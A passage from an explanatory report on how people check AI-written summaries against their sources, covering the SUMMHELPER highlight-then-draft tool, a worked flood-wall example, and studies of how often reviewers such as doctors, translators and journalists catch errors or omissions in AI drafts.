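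Studies disagree about which errors are most common when models choose the content themselves. *ARC* (2025) measured how well summaries of long documents cover the main arguments. On Canadian legal opinions, the best model scored about 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for human-written summaries, and missing facts were more common than incorrect ones. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and payers such as insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failure of all three models. The difference may come from the material. A long legal opinion contains many facts that a summary can omit, whereas summarizing a trial record for patients is more likely to prompt a model to add explanations.

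Highlighting addresses omissions more directly than unsupported claims. Once the user has marked the closure on page 71, software can check whether the draft mentions it, but it has no list of the facts that nobody marked. The models in these studies are all weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors of both kinds. A user today is unlikely to get a draft that omits half the highlights, as the drafts of 2022 did.

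A current model would most likely have kept the 300 homes. But there is no reason to expect it to restore the permit condition, because a model that follows the task more strictly will leave it out more reliably. Better models therefore reduce errors in writing but not errors in selection. The user's highlights limit what the draft covers and give the user a list to check it against, but they can't guarantee that the draft is true or that the user marked enough.

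Developers could relax the rule and let the model add any condition attached to a highlighted claim, but then the draft would contain things the user had deliberately left out. It might be better for the model to follow the highlights and separately list the conditions and attributions they cut off. For the flood wall, that list would contain the permit and the fact that the figure of 300 homes is one engineer's estimate. It would not contain the residents' request for dredging, because the user highlighted nothing in that sentence.

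## Checking the draft against the source

A reviewer has to compare the flood-wall draft with the source to find its errors. Three passes are better than one, because the reviewer can look for a different kind of error in each.

### Three passes

In the first pass, the reviewer checks every claim in the draft against the source. A sentence can contain several claims. The last sentence of the flood-wall draft includes the claims that the wall will protect homes, that there are 120 of them, and that the 2019 flood damaged them. An engineer's forecast in the source supports the first claim, but nothing in the source supports the other two. The reviewer has to check against the whole source, not just the user's highlight. "Work will begin in May" matches the highlight perfectly but fails this check because the source makes the start date depend on a permit.

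In the second pass, the reviewer looks for each highlight in the draft. The £2.4 million and May are there, but the 300 homes are missing. This pass finds content that the user chose but the model dropped or changed.

In the third pass, the user rereads the source for anything important that is in neither the highlights nor the draft. For example, nobody highlighted the residents' request for dredging and the draft doesn't include it, so the user can't find it in the other two passes.

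Checking the claims first makes sense because a false statement can do harm even if the rest of the summary is perfect, and because correcting a sentence may change which highlights it covers. But this order puts the longest pass last, when the reviewer is most tired. For an 80-page report, the officer might leave the third pass until the next morning, or give it to a colleague who hasn't seen the highlights. Any sentence the officer rewrites needs the first check again, since edits can introduce errors.

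### Why omissions are harder to find

The third pass covers much more text than the other two. Suppose the officer's summary has 60 sentences, based on 60 highlighted sentences in a 2,400-sentence report. The first pass covers the 60 sentences of the draft, the second covers the 60 highlights, and the third covers the 2,340 sentences that nobody highlighted.

Omissions are also harder to judge. Anyone can see that a year is wrong by comparing the draft with the report. But leaving out the dredging doesn't contradict any line of the report, so the reviewer has to decide whether the councillors need to know about it, and two careful reviewers might disagree.

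Some figures come from medicine, where many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026) reviews 57 studies of such tools and related ones. It reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. It cites a hallucination rate of 1.47% of note sentences and an omission rate of 3.45% of transcript sentences. A transcript is usually longer than the note, so the gap in absolute numbers is wider than these percentages suggest. However, 44% of the hallucinations could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

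Review does help. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word looks odd on the page, and a doctor can also check the note against their own memory of the consultation. The officer wasn't at the bridge inspections and can check the draft only against the report.

The officer has some of the same advantage after highlighting the report, because they have already seen page 71. Highlighting helps less if they skipped that page, since they may well skip it again. One remedy is to write down the councillors' likely questions before opening the draft.

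### How SUMMHELPER links the draft to the source

A *source link* connects a passage of the draft to the source passage it appears to come from. SUMMHELPER shows the draft next to the source, with the user's highlights still visible. When the user points at a sentence in the draft, that sentence and the matching source text turn bold. Clicking the sentence gives both a blue background, which stays while the user looks at other sentences.

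Slobodkin and colleagues find the matches by comparing words. The software first reduces every word to its dictionary form, or *lemma*, so "homes" becomes "home" and "ate" becomes "eat". It then compares each draft sentence with each source sentence to find their *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Many of these matches are meaningless, because almost any two sentences share words such as "the" and "in". The software therefore ignores such common words and punctuation, and counts only the remaining content words. It keeps any match with at least three content words. Because some highlights are only a few words long, it also keeps a shorter match that covers at least 25% of a highlight's content words.

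A model may also reorder the words of a source sentence, so the software removes the matched words from the draft sentence and searches again. It runs up to four searches for each pair of sentences.

Here is the result of applying these rules to the last sentence of the flood-wall draft, "The wall will protect the 120 homes damaged in 2019":

| Source sentence | Content words in the longest match | Link? |
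|---|---|---|
| 1. The council approved a £2.4 million flood wall on Tuesday. | wall | No |
| 2. Work will begin in May if the environment agency grants a permit. | none | No |
| 3. Mill Lane residents had asked for dredging instead. | none | No |
| 4. An engineer said the wall would protect 300 homes. | wall, protect, home | Yes |
| 5. The last flood, in 2019, damaged 120 homes. | 120, home | No |

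Sentence 4 gets a link because the match has three content words. The match with sentence 1 is only one word, "wall", which makes up no more than a fifth of that sentence's highlight.

Surprisingly, sentence 5 has no highlight, even though the wrong figure came from it. It shares four content words with the draft sentence, but in a different order. The source has "2019", "damaged" and then "120 homes", whereas the draft has "120 homes", "damaged" and then "2019". As a result, no match contains more than two content words, which is below the threshold. Searching again doesn't help because each match has to meet the threshold by itself. The rule for short matches doesn't help either, because it applies only to sentences that already have a highlight.

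A reviewer who follows the link sees "protect the 120 homes" in the draft and "protect 300 homes" in the source, and still has to notice that the numbers differ. The software links sentences with similar words, so it would have produced the same link if the draft had said 300. A reviewer who takes the bold type as confirmation will miss the error.

A simple addition would be to mark any number, date or name in a draft sentence that doesn't appear in the linked source text. This would flag "120" and "2019". It wouldn't catch the missing permit condition, because the sentence about May contains nothing that the source lacks. A reviewer could catch that error by following the link and reading the source sentence to the end.

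The links could also run from each highlight to the draft, so the system could list highlights with no match. This would make the second pass quicker. But the list would be empty for the flood-wall draft, because the highlight "would protect 300 homes" has a match even though the draft leaves out its most important word.

Slobodkin and colleagues chose word matching because it is fast enough to update the links whenever the user stops typing for more than a second. They also tried matching by meaning, which was much slower and added little. Six people who each summarised two articles with the system rated the links 4.3 out of 5 for helping them assess the summary. However, word matching suits a model that stays close to the wording of the highlights, as SUMMHELPER's does. If a draft said "Construction starts in spring", the software would not link it to "Work will begin in May". A missing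 link is therefore weak evidence that a claim is unsupported, especially with models that paraphrase freely.

Matching by meaning has its own errors. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports work from 2023 in which software picked three source sentences for each summary sentence and analysts judged whether they supported it. In one version, GPT-3.5 summarised the documents directly. In another, a separate program extracted important sentences and GPT-3.5 rewrote them, which resembles select-then-review with a machine making the selection. The software found better matches for the rewritten extracts, partly because it had only the extract to search. Even then, the matched sentences fully supported only 58.9% of summary sentences about disasters such as floods and fires, and 74% or more for news and reports on cyber threats.

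When the linked passage doesn't support a sentence, the sentence may be wrong or the software may have picked the wrong passage. The reviewer has to check the rest of the source to find out which. Limiting the search to the user's highlights would make links more accurate on average, but it would prevent any link to sentence 5.

### Showing support and showing suspected errors

Links and similar aids can speed up checking, as the short citations in *Attribute First, then Generate* did. But this helps only if people still find the errors, and one experiment gives good reason to worry that they may not.

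In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question, then the same facts wherever they appeared in the answer. Readers saw both as coloured highlights. They recruited 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students, chosen at random, saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

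| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers that students judged correctly | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers that students judged correctly | 72% | 55% |

With highlights, students worked about a quarter faster and accepted more of the right answers. They also accepted 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% without highlights. Results varied a lot from student to student, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Students probably accepted more answers because the colours showed that the model had used the facts in the question, and they took this as a sign that it had used them correctly.

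Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right and highlights help once more than about 75% of answers are correct. But overall accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed error as equally bad. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, then at the rates in the experiment, students without highlights would wrongly reject about 201 right answers and accept 14 wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject 147 right answers and accept 23 wrong ones. The officer would probably prefer the extra false alarms, since each one takes a minute of rereading, whereas a missed error reaches the councillors.

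Links can also increase trust in a bad answer. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films that was roughly half false. Participants first rated a plain version, then several versions with different markings. Numbered references to the source raised average trust from 2.63 to 3.40 on a seven-point scale, although the wording of the answer was the same. They also lowered the rating for how easy the answer was to check, from 4.29 to 3.81. Highlighting the relevant parts of the source had similar effects. Participants commented that the markings could be overwhelming and distracting.

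Do and colleagues also tested *factuality scores*, which estimate how well each part of an answer agrees with the source. One version coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. It raised trust to 3.31, but also raised the rating for ease of checking to 4.74. Among the 17 people who had at first considered the answer fairly accurate, trust fell once they saw the scores, as it should with a good aid. However, the researchers wrote the scores by hand, so the colours were always right. A real detector will sometimes colour a false phrase green. The study also measured only opinions, so it can't show whether the scores would have helped anyone find more errors.

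*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents a different approach, in which a model ranks source sentences so that the ones needed to confirm or refute a claim come as early as possible. The best method picks one sentence at a time, taking account of those already picked, so that each sentence adds something new. The reader goes down the list and stops when they have seen enough.

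Five computer science students used this method and a more common one, in which a model selects a fixed set of evidence. The test covered 100 claims.

| | Ranked evidence | Fixed set of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Average number of sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the difference comes from cases where the fixed set wasn't enough and readers couldn't ask for more. So the study supports giving reviewers access to more evidence at least as much as it supports ranking. The percentages are rough because the study had only five participants.

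Ranking would suit the sentence about the 120 homes, because the reviewer needs both sentences 4 and 5 to see the error. But every claim in the benchmark had known evidence that could settle it, while an invented claim often has nothing in the source for or against it. The reviewer would then have to read down the list until they gave up, and they might stop too early if the list was short and looked relevant.

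All these aids except the factuality scores show the reviewer where support might be. An aid can instead point to likely errors, as spellcheckers do. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Of the 42 translators in the study, 24 did the main editing task. Six of them worked without highlights, and the other 18 saw suspicious words highlighted. The highlights were based on other translators' corrections for one group of six, a trained error detector for another, and the translation model's own uncertainty for the third.

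The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as a wrong number or a missing "no". This table gives the share that the translators corrected:

| Planted error | No highlights | Other translators' corrections | Error detector | Model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
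| Missing negation | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

Highlights raised the overall catch rate by 16 to 19 percentage points. The rows for single errors are much less reliable because each cell represents six people, so 17% is one person. Even professional translators who saw the highlights based on the model's uncertainty left 40% of the errors uncorrected, although those highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages.

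One reason may be that many highlights were false alarms, which several translators found distracting. Most translators thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the catch rates suggest they had. The highlights didn't consistently save time, and their effect on editing differed by language. Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less.

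In these experiments, marking agreement made people worse at finding errors, while marking suspected errors made them better. The tasks and participants were too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that a review screen should use its brightest colours for mismatches. In the flood-wall draft, that would mean marking "120" and leaving the sentence about the council's approval plain. Reviewers may then stop reading the unmarked text. Two of the three kinds of highlights in Sarti and colleagues' study left more than a third of the planted errors unmarked, so a draft should never be considered reviewed just because it has no marks.

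### What a correction costs the reviewer

A reviewer who notices an error still has to do something about it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, tested whether the work involved puts reviewers off. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each next to a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and were asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

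Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers varied three things at random:

- Some participants who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, and others only had to reject it.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

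People who had to enter the right figure rejected significantly fewer figures. They accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer right ones by mistake, so accuracy was roughly the same, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028). The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak. It is still a concern for summaries, where a missed error usually matters more than an unnecessary second look. Correcting a summary can also mean searching an 80-page report and rewriting a sentence, which is much more work than typing one number from a table in plain view.

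Bonuses had no consistent effect. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best. Starting with three wrong figures didn't make people noticeably more careful with the rest, so a few bad examples at the start of a session may not be much of a warning.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else in the study. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so making someone more sceptical might not make them a better reviewer. But it would be sensible not to leave the review of an AI tool entirely to its keenest supporters.

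The type of error made a large difference:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two digits swapped | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The figure of 120 homes is an error of the second type, a real number from the wrong place. Participants caught most of these, but they had only one small table to search. The May start date is closer to the third type, because the words are in the source and the reviewer has to understand why they are not enough. Wrong figures generally didn't slow participants down (54 seconds, compared with 55 for right ones).

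Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the figures and others correct the rejected ones. An office could do the same with summaries, with one person flagging doubtful sentences with a single click and a colleague repairing them. Flagging leaves the text unchanged, so a false alarm can't introduce a new error.

An officer who works alone knows that every flag means more work later. This may discourage flagging, just as the required correction did in the experiment, so each repair has to be quick. When the officer flags "120", the system could show all of sentence 4 and offer to replace the number with 300. The officer would need to check that suggestion too, and the full sentence would also show them that the figure is an engineer's forecast.

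## The alternative: editing a complete automatic draft

Translators have long edited the output of translation software, and this tends to make them faster, especially when the output is good. It is less clear whether the same holds for summaries.

### Editing a draft or writing by hand

Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, ran the first large experiment on the question. They hired 72 people with experience in writing, journalism or communication to summarise ten short texts each. Half worked on British news articles and half on Reddit posts in which people describe their own embarrassing mistakes.

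For each kind of text, 12 people wrote summaries from scratch, 12 edited drafts from Pegasus, a leading summarisation model at the time, and 12 edited summaries that other people had written. The editors didn't know whether their drafts came from a person or a machine. Another 113 people then rated the 720 finished summaries and the original drafts from 1 to 7.

Editing improved the drafts for both kinds of text, but it never produced better summaries than writing by hand:

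| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Writing by hand beat editing either kind of draft | No significant difference (p = 0.08) |
| Time | Editing human drafts took longer than writing by hand or editing AI drafts | Editing AI drafts was fastest on average, but no difference between two methods was significant |
| Difficulty | Editing human drafts felt harder than editing AI drafts | No significant difference |

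The human drafts for Reddit were the posters' own short summaries. Raters scored them below the Pegasus drafts, and many contained details that weren't in the post, which probably explains why they took so long to edit.

The more detailed ratings of the news summaries favour writing by hand, although the overall results look similar. Summaries written by hand covered the main information better than edited AI drafts did (p = 0.01), so the officer may miss important omissions when editing a draft.

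An example in the paper shows how an unsupported claim can survive editing. A news article reports that the footballer Paulinho has joined Barcelona, but the text that participants received doesn't mention the fee. Both the Pegasus draft and the edited version state that Barcelona signed him "for an undisclosed fee", a phrase so common in football news that an editor could easily overlook it. Another summary of the same article gives the fee as €40 million.

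Lai and colleagues expected people to edit worse drafts more, but they found almost no relationship between a draft's quality rating and the amount of editing. The correlation was −0.05 for Reddit posts and −0.2 for news, where −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, with lower-rated drafts edited more. Personal habits seem to have mattered more. One participant rewrote every draft in their own style, and another ignored the drafts altogether.

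Others changed very little. One participant admitted tending to "defer to the information given in the provided summaries" and add nothing major. Another complained that the draft "clouded my memory" of the article, and dealt with this by reading the article and writing a summary before looking at the draft.

Opinions varied widely on whether the drafts were useful. The drafts seemed to help most with unfamiliar subjects. Half of the people who summarised news mentioned a lack of background knowledge, for instance about cricket, compared with 8% of those who summarised Reddit posts. A draft gives such people somewhere to start, but not understanding the article also makes it harder for them to notice errors in the draft.

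These results on quality and speed are now mostly of historical interest, because current models write far better summaries than Pegasus did. The texts were also very short. Participants could read a news article in less than 40 seconds at their average speed, so they had little to gain by skipping it. With an 80-page report, post-editing could save the officer hours, so skipping the source is much more tempting.

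Newer studies suggest that the time saved depends heavily on the draft. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, 30 beginners each wrote or edited descriptions of five two-minute videos for blind viewers. Writing from scratch took 38 minutes on average. Editing a draft that a model had produced from the bare instruction "describe the scene" took 31 minutes. When the model's instructions included professional guidelines and the context of each scene, editing took only 14 minutes. (Participants wrote from scratch only for the easier cooking videos, but difficulty made little difference to editing times.)

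Savings like these are not guaranteed at work. *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care clinics. The researchers found that AI drafts could sometimes add to clinicians' editing work.

### How a draft steers its editor

One of the cooking videos in the describers' study prominently displays an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Both AI drafts left it out. Of the 16 people who described this video from scratch, 14 included the instruction. Five of the eight people who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the weaker draft did.

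These groups are small, but the difference is striking because everyone had the same instruction on the screen. People who start from a blank page have to search the video to decide what to include, while editors can focus on what is already in the draft. Editors with the weaker drafts deleted an average of 11 passages per video, compared with one for the better drafts. The researchers suggest that this correction left less attention for what was missing.

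The better drafts needed so little work that editors kept about 93% of them, compared with 67% of the weaker ones, and some errors survived as a result. An origami description included an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a turn of 90 degrees. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. A description of a neuron put a circle in the wrong place, and two of 15 editors changed that sentence.

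People who improve a draft can still keep some of its faults. One participant noticed that the draft for a scene from the film *Tangled* didn't mention that Rapunzel was hiding, and added a sentence saying so. But the new sentence called her "the woman", as the draft did, although viewers would want to know which character was hiding.

Fluent writing can also make editors more confident. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts of research papers and could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted their work. Some abstracts were the published originals, and others came from GPT-4o. Only some participants knew which kind they had.

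| Abstract | Average number of characters changed | Share that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source not disclosed | 310 | 73.0% |
| AI-written, source not disclosed | 245 | 70.6% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When participants didn't know the source, they changed the AI-written abstracts less than the human-written ones. Participants with doctorates changed the AI-written ones more, perhaps because they had more experience of what a good abstract looks like. Once participants knew the source, the difference in how much they changed human and AI abstracts was no longer significant. None of the differences in acceptance were significant either.

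Participants who didn't know the source were also slightly more confident that reviewers would accept the AI-written abstracts. Much of this seems to come from readability. Participants rated the AI text as easier to read (73 out of 100, against 68 for the human text), and when Hazra and colleagues controlled for these ratings, the effect of AI authorship on confidence shrank by almost half and was no longer significant. This is a problem for anyone who treats confidence as a sign that a text is correct, because a readable sentence can still be wrong. The acceptance rates don't show whether confidence tracked correctness, since reviewers judged whether an abstract did justice to the research and the experiment had no planted errors.

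A newsroom study shows that reading a draft closely isn't always enough. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed five student journalists for 14 weeks. The students turned news articles into TikTok videos, usually with a tool that used GPT-4 to write scripts. They typically rewrote about half of each script before performing it on camera. An editor watched each video and decided whether the students had to refilm it.

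The editor found 15 major faults, each of which meant refilming the whole video, and 19 minor ones. The AI tool had introduced 11 of the major faults and 15 of the minor ones. The students had read all the faulty lines and spoken them aloud during filming. When the researchers asked why they had kept awkward phrases, a typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK."

These proportions don't show that the tool wrote worse scripts than the students. The students used it for 20 of their 26 videos, so most of the faults would probably come from it anyway. Most faults concerned tone, length or clarity rather than facts. The most common major fault was a script so cheerful that the news sounded like an advertisement. But some phrases mattered for accuracy, such as "A little bird told me", which is a poor way to attribute information in a news report.

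The students improved with practice and criticism. Each student had to refilm their first video from the start, but three of the later videos needed no changes. The editor deserves much of the credit for what the newsroom eventually published, and an officer who reviews a summary alone has no such editor.

### How many errors doctors catch

Medicine provides some of the few direct counts of errors that professionals correct in AI drafts. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-written replies to 18 fictional patients. Four of the replies contained a serious error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, the physicians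 missed two thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. Still, 90% considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors:

- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

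Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty reply unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the reply and still left the error in. A record of their edits would show that they had worked on the message, but the patient would have received the same bad advice.

The study had no group that answered the messages without drafts, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the child's condition anyway. Still, it shows that giving a draft to a qualified professional is not enough to make it safe.

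*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result, though for only one error. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then took an hour's break and edited a model's drafts for the same cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this claim, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

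All six had already written their own note for that patient, which must have made an invented procedure easier to spot. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with a draft, but some of that saving probably came from already knowing the case.

Song and colleagues also found omissions in six of the drafts. The same information was missing from 21 of 36 notes that the physicians wrote by hand. The omitted details may therefore have been unimportant, or the physicians may tend to leave out the same important details as the model. The researchers didn't report how often the physicians restored the missing details when editing the drafts.

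Independent raters scored the unedited drafts slightly higher for correctness than the edited ones (4.45 versus 4.38 out of 5). The physicians may have introduced a few errors or removed correct details. But the raters often disagreed about correctness, and they saw each draft six times. When Song and colleagues used only the first set of ratings for each case, the difference was no longer significant. Editing did make the notes more concise.

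The strongest evidence that human review works comes from dictated notes. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, ran the study behind the drop in errors that O'Kane and colleagues cite. That drop took two rounds of review. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text first, and physicians then reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared 217 notes at each stage with a careful transcription of the recording:

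| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remainder by about half. These figures only approximate the share of errors each group caught, because either group may also have added errors.

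The comparison is unfair to the physicians, because the transcriptionists had already fixed the obvious mistakes, such as "neck veins are evaluated" in place of "follow up in 3 to 5 d". But the physicians had to find the occasional mistake in a clean text, which is closer to the officer's task, so a reduction of one half is a better guide than the overall drop.

### Discarded drafts and light edits

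Reviewers can also protect readers by refusing to use a bad draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 AI drafts of replies to patients at Stanford Health Care. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. Clinicians seem to have been choosy, using only 132 of the drafts, or about one in twelve. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use before sending them.

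However, Chen and colleagues used a language model to count the errors, and it was not very reliable. In a test on 100 messages, its error labels exactly matched a physician's in only half of the cases. The researchers also counted errors in the drafts, not in the replies that clinicians sent, so their figures don't show the share of errors that clinicians caught.

Used drafts were less likely to have obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer, but slightly more likely to have certain subtle ones, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care. The increases were about one percentage point or less, so with 132 drafts they may reflect only one or two cases. Still, they fit the pattern in the examples of the baking powder and the child with diabetes.

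Once people use a draft, they often change little of it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians in California who used software that listens to consultations and drafts notes. In the 960 notes with detailed editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, though averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 15% of the notes unchanged.

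A low edit rate doesn't prove that the drafts were accurate or that the physicians were careless. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts in detail and reported no problems in 68% of them, so a careful reviewer could reasonably leave many notes alone. But 19 of the 356, or 5.3%, contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. Fixing such an error may take very little editing. Correcting one dose in a 500-word note changes 0.2% of the words, so a reviewer who corrects it would have almost the same edit rate as one who misses it.

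A high edit rate is no easier to interpret. The physician who changed 69% of the words may have had poor drafts or strong opinions about style, like the participant in Lai and colleagues' study who rewrote everything. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of general practitioners in the UK. Of the 141 doctors who used ambient AI tools, 44% found errors in 10–30% of their notes, and 41% corrected nearly all of their notes. At least some of that 41% were probably changing notes that contained no errors.

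Edit rates can still be useful for monitoring. If an officer used to change a tenth of each summary and now changes nothing, a manager has reason to investigate. The drafts may have improved, or the officer may have stopped checking. To find out which, someone has to compare a sample of the finished summaries with their sources.

### Why reviewers catch some errors and miss others

Knowledge helps people review a draft. The physician who missed the invented splint had the least experience, and the people with doctorates edited AI-written abstracts more heavily than others. But Biro and colleagues' participants were all practising physicians, and they still missed most of the errors. The student journalists had learned to read critically, but they were new to making short videos and treated the tool as the expert. Reviewers seem to need knowledge of the particular thing that is wrong and the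 confidence to overrule the draft. A policy officer may know exactly what councillors need and still not recognise an implausible load limit for a bridge.

The type of error also matters. To find the invented splint, a physician only had to notice that the draft contained a procedure that the patient's record did not. The error in the reply about the stomach bug was harder to find, because the physician had to think of a diagnosis that the draft never mentioned, and only five of the 20 did. Small mistakes in otherwise correct sentences are also easy to miss, even when the evidence is visible, as with the paper that should have turned by 90 degrees. The officer's wrong year is this kind of mistake, while the missing bridge is more like the missing diagnosis.

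Errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. More than one in five of those drafts contained an error, while about one in 19 notes in Taylor and colleagues' study contained a potentially serious one. If rarity makes people less careful, they could catch even fewer than a third of errors in everyday work. But none of these studies tested this by varying the share of faulty drafts, and in Beck and colleagues' experiment, starting with three wrong figures didn't make people noticeably more careful afterwards.

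The final text could still improve, because there would be fewer errors to catch. The average physician in Biro and colleagues' simulation left errors in about 2.7 of the 18 replies. If serious errors were as rare as in Taylor and colleagues' notes, 18 drafts would contain about one, so even a physician who caught nothing would leave fewer errors. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough illustration of how a better model can improve the final text while the reviewer contributes less and less. Readers would be safer on average, but the person who signs would have no real control over the remaining errors.

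Reading the source before the draft probably helps too. The physicians who removed the splint had already worked through the case, and almost everyone who described the cooking video from scratch included the baking powder. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* recommends that systems consider withholding the draft until the user has watched the video once. The advice is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Song and colleagues' physicians had read the record and also written a complete note, and none of these studies compared people who read the source first with people who read the draft first.

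Reading the source can't reveal every error either. A patient's question about vaccination doesn't contain the latest guidelines, so a physician has to know them or look them up. The officer is better off, because the report contains both the right year and the bridge that the inspectors wanted closed. But the report is 80 pages long, and reading all of it before opening the draft would use up much of the time that post-editing saves. An officer who does read it all could highlight the important passages along the way.

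## The direct comparison of the two workflows

Slobodkin and colleagues ran two user studies when they built SUMMHELPER in 2023. In the first, six people used only SUMMHELPER. In the second, six different people used SUMMHELPER on one article and post-edited an automatic summary of another. Only the second study compares the workflows, but the most quotable remark about control comes from the first.

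### Six people using SUMMHELPER

For the usability study, Slobodkin and colleagues recruited six acquaintances aged 28 to 33. Each played an intern journalist summarising two news articles for social media, one of about 500 tokens (words and pieces of words) and one of about 800. Participants practised on another article first and thought aloud while they worked.

Afterwards the participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and a score from 0 to 100. The six scores were 95, 95, 90, 67.5, 90 and 82.5, averaging about 87. The researchers treat anything above 80 as excellent. The participant who gave 67.5 wanted a summary that departed further from the article's wording.

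Participants also rated individual features after each article, which gave 12 ratings per feature:

| What participants rated | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The draft covered the highlights fully | 4.7 |
| The draft didn't repeat itself | 4.6 |
| Highlighting was intuitive | 4.5 |
| The source links helped them assess the summary | 4.3 |
| The draft was coherent | 4.2 |
| The draft left out what they hadn't highlighted | 4.2 |
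| They would recommend the system | 4.2 |
| They were satisfied with the draft overall | 4.0 |
| The suggested highlights were very helpful | 3.7 |

These ratings are good for a prototype, but they are participants' impressions. SUMMHELPER's model does not use the slower lookahead method, and when the researchers checked drafts of other documents, similar models had taken roughly a fifth or more of their facts from outside the highlights. The drafts may therefore have contained quite a lot of unselected material, even though participants rated them 4.2 for leaving it out.

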